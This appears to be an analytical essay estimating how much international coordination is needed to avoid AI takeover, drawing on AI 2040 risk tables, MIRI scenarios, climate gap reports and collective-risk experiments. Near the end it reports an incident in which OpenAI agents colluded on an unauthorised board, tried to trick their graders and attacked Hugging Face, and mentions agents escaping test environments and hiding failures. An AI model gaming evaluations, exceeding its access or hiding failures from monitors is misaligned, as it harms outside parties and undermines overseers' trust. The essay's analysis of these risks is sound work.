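Plans C and D both aim at a handoff, in which people pass the remaining safety work to AI systems that they have some reason to trust. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. On those figures, effort greatly reduces the risk, yet Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of company staff and leaders. The two positions are consistent if Plan A is unlikely because, as the invented table shows, an improvement matters in proportion to the chance that the world will be in a position to use it.

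In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published a fuller version in *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) sets out the estimates that go with it. Five of the *AI 2040* authors gave odds that each plan will happen, and one of them, Eli Lifland, estimated the chance that each would avoid a takeover if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The midpoints and products below come from those figures.

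| Plan | What happens | Authors' odds | Midpoint | Risk of takeover (Lifland) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown, with AI research open to view | 3–15% | 9% | 28% | 2.5 points |
| B | The United States sabotages China's programme and spends the lead on safety | 8–15% | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8 points |
| C+ | US regulation slows the companies by at least two months | 8–25% | 16.5% | 55% | 9.1 points |
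| C | The leading company slows by at least a month, without regulation | 10–20% | 15% | 60% | 9 points |
| D | Companies race and spend at least 1% of resources on safety | 25–50% | 37.5% | 75% | 28.1 points |

The midpoints add up to 89.5 per cent, and the rest belongs to plans outside the table, including an indefinite halt. The total risk would be 54 per cent if those plans were all perfectly safe and 65 per cent if they all failed. Scaling the five midpoints up to 100 per cent gives 61 per cent. More than half of the risk comes from Plan D, which all five authors consider the most likely path.

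This total combines five people's odds with one person's risk estimates, so none of the authors necessarily agrees with it. Lifland is "very much not confident" in his precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The method gives much stronger support for that ranking than for any particular total.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, and Greenblatt disagree far more about how dangerous Plan D is than about how likely it is. Kokotajlo gives it a 30 per cent chance and Greenblatt gives it 28 per cent. But Kokotajlo thinks a race under Plan D would end in takeover 90 per cent of the time, while Greenblatt says 45 per cent. Plan D therefore adds 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's total risk and about 13 to Greenblatt's.

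The estimated risk under Plan A, the best level on the list, has also risen, though the level itself has not changed. The authors' individual figures now imply a risk of 19 to 30 per cent, about three times the 7 per cent in Greenblatt's post nine months earlier. Definitions may explain part of the increase, since Lifland's figures cover clumsy versions of each plan as well as good ones.

### What the levels leave out

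A plan can require political will without requiring coordination. Plan B takes a great deal of will but involves no coordination with China, and Plan C is restraint by one company. Only Plans A and C+ hold several developers to the same limits, and the authors' midpoints for these two add up to about a 25 per cent chance of substantial coordination. That coordination might not be enough, because even under Plan A, Lifland's figures leave a 28 per cent risk. Someone who tolerates a 10 per cent risk would therefore expect a shortfall under every plan in the table.

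The risk column also counts only AI takeover. Plan B is thought to carry a high risk of war, which its 50 per cent does not include. Lifland partly makes up for this by also estimating the chance that each plan leads to a great future, from 10 per cent for Plan D to 42 per cent for Plan A. Weighted by the same midpoints, the chance of a great future is about 20 per cent and the chance of avoiding takeover is about 39 per cent. In about half of the futures where people keep control of AI, something else goes wrong or the result is merely tolerable.

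Another objection is that the probabilities treat political will as something no one can influence, when politicians can change their minds and people can persuade them. The method can account for this, as the calculation about moving ten points shows, but only if someone knows how much work each shift would take, which nobody has measured. The sum also treats the risk at each level as fixed, although the circumstances that bring about an agreement may also change the risk.

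### Asking what each route requires

A second method is to list the conditions that each route to safety depends on and judge which are likely to hold. A single number for Plan A does not show these conditions. Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, use this method in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They consider four dangers: loss of control, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian regime. They then describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI.

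The conditions in the right-hand column follow from how each scenario works. They are the main ones, not a complete list.

| Scenario | What governments do | What has to be true for it to end well |
|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Regulate little, much as today | Safety is cheap enough for rival companies to pay for it, and defences keep up with misuse |
| US National Project | The United States races to superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide | The project solves alignment within its lead, rivals neither steal the model nor attack, and its leaders do not abuse their power |
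| Threat of Sabotage | States deter and disrupt one another's projects | Each can see what the others are building, sabotage works in time, and nobody escalates to war |
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop AI development, then probably use them | The great powers agree, they can find the chips, and the halt lasts until somebody knows how to build safe systems |

Barnett and Scher judge that every scenario except the last, an off switch and halt, carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* of the research defines an off switch as the ability to monitor and restrict AI development. The argument for a halt is that each of the other three scenarios leaves at least one of the four dangers unaddressed. A national project might control its AI and still provoke a war or end in dictatorship, and sabotage might delay everyone without making anybody's system safe.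 A halt would address all four dangers because nobody would have the system that causes them. MIRI's team later turned this scenario into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

The method is good at showing how conditions combine. If a route needs three independent conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of working. If any one of the three is enough, the chance is 87.5 per cent. A halt needs both American and Chinese consent, so it is unlikely if either is unlikely, whereas if one way of finding hidden chips fails, another may still work.

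A long list of conditions can make any plan look hopeless, though. Ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each have only a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding, and a critic can always divide a step in two. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right for Plan A, but then decided that this showed how hard the problem was and didn't count against the plan. A fair comparison would divide the alternatives just as finely. Light-Touch looks simple because nobody has to do anything new, but it too can succeed only if machines that nobody has built behave in certain ways.

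### Whether a halt is the right answer

Barnett and Scher's verdict is an estimate of need. It covers which route would be safe if the world took it, but not how likely governments are to choose that route. Anyone deciding what to work on needs to consider both. In the *AI 2040* figures, Plan A is almost three times as likely as Plan D to avoid takeover (72 against 25 per cent), but Plan D is about four times as likely to happen. The chance that Plan D happens and takeover is avoided is therefore 9.4 per cent, against 6.5 per cent for Plan A. People who prepared only for an international agreement would do nothing to help in the Plan D futures.

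A second objection is that a halt may not last. *AI 2040* describes a halt called Plan S, in which an agreement covers 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power and research slows at least tenfold. According to Hamamoto, the authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. It is also simpler, so regulators with little expertise are less likely to spoil it. The authors still recommend Plan A because they think a halt would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Safety researchers would have only old models to study during the halt, so the race would restart with less progress on safety than a slowdown would have brought.

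Several critics, including Tom Davidson, add that computing power may accumulate while development is stopped, which would make the next race faster. The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, thinks the biggest risk, even for Plan A, is a deal that moves too slowly and falls apart. He cites the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted decades but expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years.

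MIRI's president, Nate Soares, replies that the extra research Plan A makes possible may not be worth having. He expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest finding would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he doubts people would listen to it. He does see one way Plan A could help, by producing evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

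Behind this disagreement are two quantities, how long a deal would hold and how hard alignment is, and a small invented example shows how they trade off. Suppose a halt that lasts long enough leaves a 5 per cent risk, while one that collapses leaves 80 per cent, slightly worse than a race today. If *h* is the chance that it lasts, the risk is

*80% × (1 − h) + 5% × h*

This is below Lifland's 28 per cent for a slowdown if *h* is above 69 per cent. Someone who thinks alignment is so hard that a slowdown carries a 60 per cent risk should prefer a halt if *h* is above 27 per cent. Soares and *AI 2040* could therefore agree on how fragile treaties are and still recommend different treaties.

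Other critics reject the list of scenarios altogether. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist quoted by Mowshowitz, sees a deep divide between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. On Lee's view, Light-Touch might easily meet its conditions. Listing the conditions won't settle that dispute, but it shows where the two sides disagree, which a single total can't do.

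### A gap report, on the climate model

Climate policy has a mature method for comparing what countries promise with what the world needs. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an Emissions Gap Report, which compares the emissions that countries' pledges would produce with those compatible with a temperature limit. The 2026 edition came out on 21 October. The world emitted greenhouse gases equal to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

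| Compared with 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut needed | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries keep their pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Gap | 10–13 points | 30–34 points |
| Gap in billions of tonnes | About 6 to 8 | About 18 to 20 |

UNEP bases the needed cuts on the path that exceeds 1.5°C of warming by the least. That path would give a 66 per cent chance of holding peak warming to about 1.7 to 1.8°C and a roughly 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. Writers on AI rarely state both a limit and the odds of meeting it, as UNEP does here. UNEP also links effort to harm by projecting warming by 2100, which is 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges in full, and about 2.1°C if countries also meet their net-zero targets.

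One gap lies between what governments are doing and what they have promised, and a second lies between what they have promised and what is needed. The same two gaps can exist in AI. A company can fall short of its own safety framework, and a framework could be too weak even if every company followed it.

The first gap can narrow simply because a pledge is weakened or withdrawn. In the 2026 edition, the gap between policies and pledges seemed to have narrowed, but largely because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and UNEP had stopped counting its pledge. When Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026, the gap between its promises and its conduct may well have narrowed too, though nobody became any safer. A gap report on AI would therefore need to compare each company's conduct with what is needed as well as with what it promised.

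Even the mature method produces estimates that change from year to year. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* lowered projected warming under full pledges to 2.3–2.5°C, from 2.6–2.8°C the year before, and attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method. In the 2026 edition the figure was back at 2.6°C, which one co-author blamed on the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Emissions fell by only about 0.16 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2025, too little for UNEP to tell whether they had peaked, according to Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026).

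### What AI would need for a gap report

Restraint in AI has no common unit of measurement like the one used for greenhouse gases. Climate scientists convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, so a tonne saved in one country can stand in for a tonne saved in another. The nearest candidate for AI is computing power, and *AI 2040* shows how it might work. Safety research gets the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips running for a year under Plan D and 100 billion under Plan A, which is 200,000 times as much. If this accounted for the whole difference in takeover risk between the plans, each tenfold increase would lower the risk by about nine percentage points.

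Plan A stretches the most dangerous period, from AI that automates coding to AI capable of a takeover, from about one year to about six. It gives safety research a million researcher-years instead of 200 and opens research to outside inspection. A chip-year of safety work with no time to learn from it is probably worth much less than one in a slow and open programme. Restraint doesn't add up across AI developers the way emissions cuts do, because one reckless developer can undo the others' caution.

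AI also lacks an inventory. Countries report their emissions in some detail, and scientists can check those reports against fuel sales and measurements of the air. For AI, even basic figures are uncertain. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested reducing that to about 10 per cent. Dean and Larsen's example starts from 66 per cent. MIRI's highest estimate of the chips that smugglers have brought into China is ten times its lowest.

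Kokotajlo's figures could still be the first entry in a gap report. Companies spend about 50 per cent and he proposes 10. The companies that signed the White House accord promised nothing about the pace of research, so the gap is about 40 points. In August the AI Futures Project suggested stricter shares, perhaps 70 per cent of computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work done in the open, which would leave 5 per cent for everything else. But these gaps are between practice and a proposal. To establish that 10 per cent is needed, somebody would have to show that it keeps the risk below a stated limit and that 15 per cent doesn't.

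The third missing piece is a tested model that links effort to harm. UNEP can say that every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five years of emissions at the present rate, adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Scientists can test this relationship because the world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. Cotton-Barratt's risk contours would link effort to harm for AI if anybody could measure them, but there has been no AI catastrophe to test them against.

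A partial substitute is to measure harms that do happen. Researchers could count how often models get out of their test environments, or how often monitoring misses unauthorised actions, and see whether companies that spend more on safety have fewer failures. This would give a tested model for small accidents. Researchers would still have to judge whether it also held for catastrophes, especially for systems able to hide what they were doing.

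### Which error is worse

None of the three methods gives a precise figure for the coordination needed, so anyone who acts on an estimate has to consider what happens if it is wrong. Acting on an estimate that is too low risks catastrophe, but acting on one that is too high can also do damage. How much coordination to aim for depends on how these two harms compare.

Measure coordination on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose each unit too few does harm *u* and each unit too many does harm *o*. Let *F* be the chance that the present amount is already enough. One more unit then does harm *o* with probability *F* and prevents harm *u* with probability 1 − *F*. It is worth adding as long as (1 − *F*)*u* is larger than *Fo*, so people should keep adding until

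*F = u / (u + o)*

Here is an invented forecast of the need:

| Coordination needed | Probability | Chance that this amount is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | 30% | 60% |
| 60 | 20% | 80% |
| 80 | 15% | 95% |
| 100 | 5% | 100% |

If the two errors are equally harmful, *F* should reach 50 per cent, and 40 units are enough. If falling short is nine times as harmful as overshooting, *F* should reach 90 per cent, which takes 80 units, even though the average need is 47. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore want very different treaties if they disagree about how harmful each error is.

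The most obvious harm from too much coordination is delay. About 60 million people die every year. If safe advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would therefore be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. On Lifland's figures, Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years and lowers the risk of takeover by 47 points compared with a race, or nearly 5 points a year. The delay would be justified even if only a small fraction of takeovers led to extinction. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1 per cent should reject the same delay, because it would lower the risk by at most 0.01 points a year.

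A slowdown need not give up all the benefits of AI, either. In *AI 2040* the American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, in the middle of the slowdown. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts that such growth is realistic. If it is unrealistic because AI will change the economy much less than *AI 2040* assumes, people would also lose less by waiting.

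Concentrated power is harder to weigh, since both errors can cause it. Anyone who can shut down every large data centre has a lot of power, and some critics of Plan A see control over computing power as a step towards dictatorship. The plan tries to limit this risk by letting companies in many countries catch up with the leaders and by making research public. A race also concentrates power, in the company or government that wins it. Among futures that avoid takeover, Lifland expects coordination to lead to better outcomes, with 58 per cent turning out great under Plan A and 40 per cent under Plan D. But he recommends Plan A, and a critic who expected governments to misuse the controls could rank the plans the other way round.

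Strict restraint by only some developers poses a different danger, because it can hand the lead to the least careful one. If estimates of how much coordination is needed rise and only conscientious companies respond, the extra restraint can raise the risk. In the formula, *o* would then include some chance of catastrophe, which would weaken the case for aiming high. Overestimating how long a halt must last can have the same effect, because the halt may lose political support and collapse halfway.

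The effects of partial success therefore matter a great deal. Greenblatt thinks Plan A would still work reasonably well if governments carried it out badly or only in part, because verification and open research already help a lot by themselves. If so, aiming too high does little harm. Plan B, by contrast, works badly when only part of it is carried out. Its authors warn that a government could easily carry out the sabotage without the slowdown, which would combine the dangers of a race with an early start to the conflict.

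## Why the shortfall is hard to estimate

How likely the world is to fall short depends partly on whether the coordination needed and the coordination to expect are correlated, so sound estimates of each are not enough to determine it.

Suppose safety is equally likely to require a 12-month slowdown or none, and developers are equally likely to deliver a 12-month slowdown or none. The required and actual slowdowns are then equal on average, but the chance of falling short could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on how the two are correlated.

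| How supply relates to need | Possible futures | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks need | Both 0, or both 12 | 0% |
| It ignores need | All four combinations, equally likely | 25% |
| It runs against need | Need 12 and supply 0, or need 0 and supply 12 | 50% |

The chance of falling short is (1 − *ρ*)/4, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two, which goes from 1 in the top row to −1 in the bottom row.

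Each of these patterns is plausible. The supply of coordination would rise with the need for it if dangerous systems misbehaved openly, because frightened developers would hold back most when restraint was most needed. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, after its own failures, are a small example. Supply would be unrelated to need if it depended mainly on elections, trade disputes and antitrust law, which have nothing to do with how hard it is to make AI safe. Supply would fall as need rose if AI progress were very fast, because safety researchers and negotiators would have less time and each government would have more reason to fear falling behind. The same would happen if the most dangerous systems were also the best at seeming harmless.

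The correlation matters less to someone who thinks the needed coordination is unlikely. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the 12 months are needed and a 97 per cent chance that they won't occur. The chance of falling short is then between 47 and 50 per cent, however the two are related. If the chance that they won't occur is only 60 per cent, the range is 10 to 50 per cent.

More data won't reveal the correlation, since measuring it would take many cases in which both need and supply were known, and the world is going through this only once. A better model could help by dividing the future according to causes that affect both. In this invented example, progress is as likely to be fast as slow:

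| Progress | Chance that 12 months are needed | Chance that they don't occur | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Slow | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 45% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 35 per cent, which is ten points too low, because the chance of a slowdown is 30 per cent overall but only 10 per cent in the futures where one is necessary. Forecasters could therefore estimate how likely a slowdown would be if it turned out to be necessary, rather than how likely it is overall. They could likewise give separate odds for Greenblatt's levels under fast and slow progress.

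### When nobody knows where the danger starts

How much coordination to expect also depends on what people know about how much is needed. In Barrett's model, all ten states cooperated when the threshold was known, but not when it was uncertain.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 400 German students in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend, plus €20 to cover losses. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. But each member lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips. Half the groups knew they needed 150. The other half knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after they had bought their chips. Before buying, the students made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding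 pledges of their own contributions.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, while none of the other 20 did. In the versions where the size of the loss was fixed, groups that knew the threshold bought 151 chips on average and the others bought 77, despite having proposed higher targets (166 against 152). Only 2 per cent of students who knew the threshold bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 82 per cent of those who didn't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, avoided the loss.

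The incentives are the same as in Barrett's model. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, so the buyer pays €1 for a benefit of €0.20.

If the range is *w* chips wide, one chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/*w*. Let *X* be the loss to each member, *c* the price of a chip and *b* what each chip pays every member. Buying makes sense for an individual, provided the others do their part, if

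*w ≤ X / (c − b)*

With these stakes, the limit is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested ranges on both sides of this limit, with ten groups for each range.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
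| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the two experiments probably share those groups and are not fully independent evidence.

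The formula also gives some grounds for hope about AI, because the limit rises with the stakes. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, even the widest range would have been within the limit. A government that considered loss of control far worse than a few years of restraint might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about how much cooperation was needed. But it would have to believe the danger was real. If it gave only a 10 per cent chance that any threshold existed, the loss would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Neither experiment tested this by raising the stakes.

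### Warnings and the price of knowing

People may learn more about a danger as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 240 people at an Australian university. They played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay in up to $4 a round. If the group's total contributions fell below a threshold, each player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. After five rounds, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

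| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| It was $120 | $119 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | $101 | 42% |
| The same, then between $84 and $156 | $109 | 38% |
| The same, then between $108 and $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vague warning didn't help. Groups that received it paid slightly more, but it also ruled out the low thresholds that a small payment would have met. The precise warning seems to have helped, though with ten groups in each row, the rise from 42 to 61 per cent could be chance. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe. That was $22 a person, and most were aiming for $20.

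Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that a warning may have to narrow the uncertainty to between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold, though they caution that the experiments don't show how precise it must be in real negotiations. Estimates of how long AI safety work will take range from months to decades, so nobody is close to that precision. The surest way to find a threshold is to get near it, so a warning may also come too late to use.

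Uncertainty about when a disaster might strike has different effects from uncertainty about how much restraint is needed. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar game with 246 people, some of whom didn't know which round would be the last. Those players contributed earlier but less equally, and groups appeared to succeed less often when the uncertainty was large. Not knowing when dangerous AI will arrive might therefore encourage early action, but it could also leave a few careful developers carrying most of the burden.

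Someone could also pay for research to find the threshold. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population whose members can do this before deciding whether to contribute. When learning the threshold took only a hundredth of what each member has, groups succeeded more often at nearly every level of risk, but when it took a tenth, as much as contributing, they succeeded less often. Knowing the threshold is never worth more to a member than the amount of a contribution. A member with a great deal at stake would contribute anyway, so the knowledge saves them at most a contribution that wasn't needed.

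In the simulation, when group members shared what they learned about the threshold, one informed member could coordinate a whole group, and cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk. But members also left it to each other to pay for the information. Research into how much restraint AI requires has the same problem, because every developer could use the findings, including those that paid nothing. Governments could fund this research, which would cost far less than delaying frontier development by a year. The simulation assumes that payment reveals the exact threshold, which no AI research can do at present. It also includes sources that falsely report that no contributions are needed. Groups did worse while these sources were present, especially when the sources had many connections, and recovered after they were removed. A prominent developer that played down the need for restraint could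 do similar damage.

### From students to governments

The experiments show that uncertainty about a threshold can, by itself, break up cooperation that is otherwise easy. They don't show how often this would happen among governments, or that a treaty on AI would fail 20 times out of 20.

Governments have some advantages over the students in Magdeburg, who chose once and anonymously. Governments can negotiate for years, watch each other and punish a defector by withholding chips. Even a small change in the rules can help. In *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, groups with an uncertain threshold held a non-binding vote that had to be unanimous. They often agreed on the best total contribution and mostly kept to it.

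Other differences make coordination on AI harder. A student who bought no chips saved a few euros, but a developer that breaks an agreement might win the race. The students were equals, while the United States and China could each wreck an agreement alone. The rules gave every student the same range of possible thresholds, whereas governments disagree about the range and even about whether there is a threshold.

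*The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses the worry that students are unusual people. It reports an experiment with 1,500 people representative of Spain's population by gender, age and education. In groups of five, each had €5 that a thief might steal, and the group could reduce the risk by paying enough into a common pot. Participants knew that the necessary amount was either €5 or €10. Some also knew that the two were equally likely, but this made no difference to what they gave. Nobody knew the exact amount, so the study can't confirm the contrast between known and unknown thresholds. It did find that people who disliked risk gave less and expected others to give less too. Fear of a catastrophe may therefore do little to increase cooperation if the people who feel it also expect others to give less.

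Brañas-Garza and colleagues also cite an experiment with participants in the 2015 Paris climate conference, who on average disliked unknown odds. But each participant chose alone, so the experiment shows little about how they would bargain. More experiments could narrow this part of the uncertainty fairly cheaply. The most useful would give players unequal power, reward them for breaking the agreement, and use experienced negotiators who answer to somebody else.

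### What an incident can show

Real incidents involve real developers and higher stakes, but they are harder to interpret because one event can change how much coordination is needed, how much occurs, and people's estimates of both. Suppose a forecaster thinks safety needs a 12-month slowdown and expects one of 3 months. Then AI agents break into another company's systems. The forecaster decides the problem is harder than it looked and raises the need to 15 months, then subtracts a month for the repairs that follow, leaving 14. Because people are alarmed, the forecaster now expects a 5-month slowdown, so the gap is still 9 months. If the alarm fades and the expected slowdown returns to 3 months, the gap grows to 11.

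The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the best-studied case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack over several days on a message board that the company had not authorised. Greenblatt also ranked Plans A to E. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, much of the board's activity concerned hacking challenges that seemed impossible to pass honestly. The agents tried to trick the software that scored their answers, and the attack grew out of their efforts to understand how that software worked.

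This shows that agents at a leading company could organise a serious attack without anyone telling them to, and that the barriers meant to contain them failed. It is less clear what this implies about the need for coordination. If the agents were only trying to get a better score, OpenAI might prevent a repeat by removing impossible tasks and securing the scorer. But it is also alarming that such an ordinary goal was enough to make them attack an outside company. The agents did not all behave alike, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, describes one that judged the activity malicious and took no part.

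Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* could not trace how the behaviour began. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, and virtually all their data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but both matters were outside the agreed scope. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cases they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, so the narrow scope limited the investigation more than censorship did. One reader on LessWrong called for the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash.

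It is just as hard to tell how much the attack changed anyone's willingness to hold back. OpenAI paused some training because of it, but the US and Chinese governments still rejected a slowdown two months later. Amodei's essay and the employees' petition appeared in the same period, and we can't observe what would have happened without the attack.

A quiet year can be as hard to read as an eventful one. Take three possibilities that a forecaster considers equally likely at first, with invented chances that each would produce a serious public incident within a year:

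| Possibility | Chance of an incident | Belief after an incident | Belief after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to make safe | 30% | 27% | 37% |
| It is hard, and failures are visible | 60% | 55% | 21% |
| It is hard, and systems hide their failures | 20% | 18% | 42% |

An incident raises the probability of danger overall but lowers the probability of hidden danger. After a year without an incident, hidden danger becomes the leading possibility. Someone who is reassured by every year without an incident will therefore be most reassured when warnings are least likely.

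Better data would help more with this difficulty than with any of the others. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But we don't know how many comparable tasks the agents attempted, and 44 failures would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might not be in a billion. The count also depends on monitoring, since companies that watch their agents closely will find more failures. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let outside experts run the models involved and study their training data. This would show which failures are becoming more common and which fixes work, though it would miss any failures the systems managed to hide.

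### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of coordination can change how much coordination occurs. In one case from Roussel and colleagues' model, a state should pause only if it is at least 70 per cent sure that its rival will. If two such governments both believe a published forecast that each has a 60 per cent chance of pausing, neither pauses and the true chance is zero. If the forecast is 80 per cent, both pause. Only forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent would prove correct.

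Developers can reason in the same way. Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. *What if we just didn’t build AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counters this fatalism by arguing that technology is the product of human choices. That is right, because a widespread belief that nobody will stop gives each developer a reason to continue. But people can reject fatalism and still expect coordination to fail if the parties distrust each other or gain too much by racing.

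A confident forecast that an agreement will be reached can make it less likely, because people may then work less for it. Suppose the true chance of an agreement is 90 per cent minus half the published forecast. A forecast of 90 per cent then makes the true chance 45 per cent, and a forecast of 20 per cent makes it 80. Only a forecast of 60 per cent is correct. Unlike self-fulfilling forecasts, which can have more than one right answer, self-defeating ones may have only one, but to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react.

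*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models groups whose members can cooperate, defect, or cooperate and also pay for a protective measure that works only if enough members join. When nearly everyone defects, making the measure more effective doesn't help it spread, because one supporter can't activate it alone. Under some conditions, the initial mix of behaviours determines which of three stable outcomes follows: everyone cooperates, everyone defects, or defectors coexist with members who pay for protection. The model's players copy successful behaviour and have no beliefs about the future, so the model is evidence that the initial mix can matter, but not that forecasts affect that mix.

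Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what people believe. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, many students who didn't know the threshold used their proposals to encourage others to give. Some named less than the safest target because they thought a lower figure would be more credible. An AI researcher who publishes an estimate of the coordination needed, or a government that announces how much it would accept, may also be choosing a figure for its effect on others.

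Conditional forecasts are a better remedy for this than more data on past forecasts, which would do little. For example, "If both governments accept inspections, there is a 70 per cent chance that they will keep the agreement for two years" gives neither side much reason to give up or relax. Forecasters can also keep some predictions sealed until the outcome is known. Sealed predictions test skill better, but nobody can use them to make decisions in the meantime.

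### How AI could change coordination

Estimates based on earlier treaties assume that governments will negotiate and check compliance much as they did before. AI could change both. It might find compromises that negotiators missed, examine satellite images for hidden data centres, or inspect a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, which would protect the rival's secrets.

AI already helps with oversight on a small scale. According to SC Magazine UK, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied for its models. Three people with six days on site could hardly have read so much material unaided. But they were relying on OpenAI's models to examine the conduct of OpenAI's models. China and the United States would each have an obvious objection to an AI inspector from the other. An AI inspector would also have to withstand attempts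 to fool it, and the July agents put great effort into fooling an automated judge.

The same abilities could make agreements harder to keep. AI that found better training methods would weaken any cap on computing faster. AI could also help governments invent plausible excuses or flood a negotiation with false reports. Nobody knows which effects will be larger.

The shortfall is also hard to estimate because it depends on when coordination tools arrive. Tools that make verification trustworthy would help a great deal if they arrived a year before the most dangerous period, but little if they arrived a year after it. The AI progress that produces these tools also brings that period closer, so faster progress might improve people's ability to coordinate but leave them less time to do so.

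Slower progress could make coordination harder or easier. Chips would become cheaper and more organisations would be able to build advanced systems, but people might understand the danger better and inspectors' methods would improve. Companies may also find it easier to give up a distant benefit than one they are about to collect, which is a reason to negotiate early even if the tools are poor.

Trials could settle part of this soon. One of two friendly governments could hide a forbidden training run in a data centre, let an AI system inspect it, and the two could count how often the system found the run. Only real negotiations can show whether rivals would trust the result.

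### Why success would leave little evidence

If the world reaches 2040 without an AI catastrophe, people will disagree about the reason. Coordination may have prevented one, or AI may never have been that dangerous, or the world may have been lucky.

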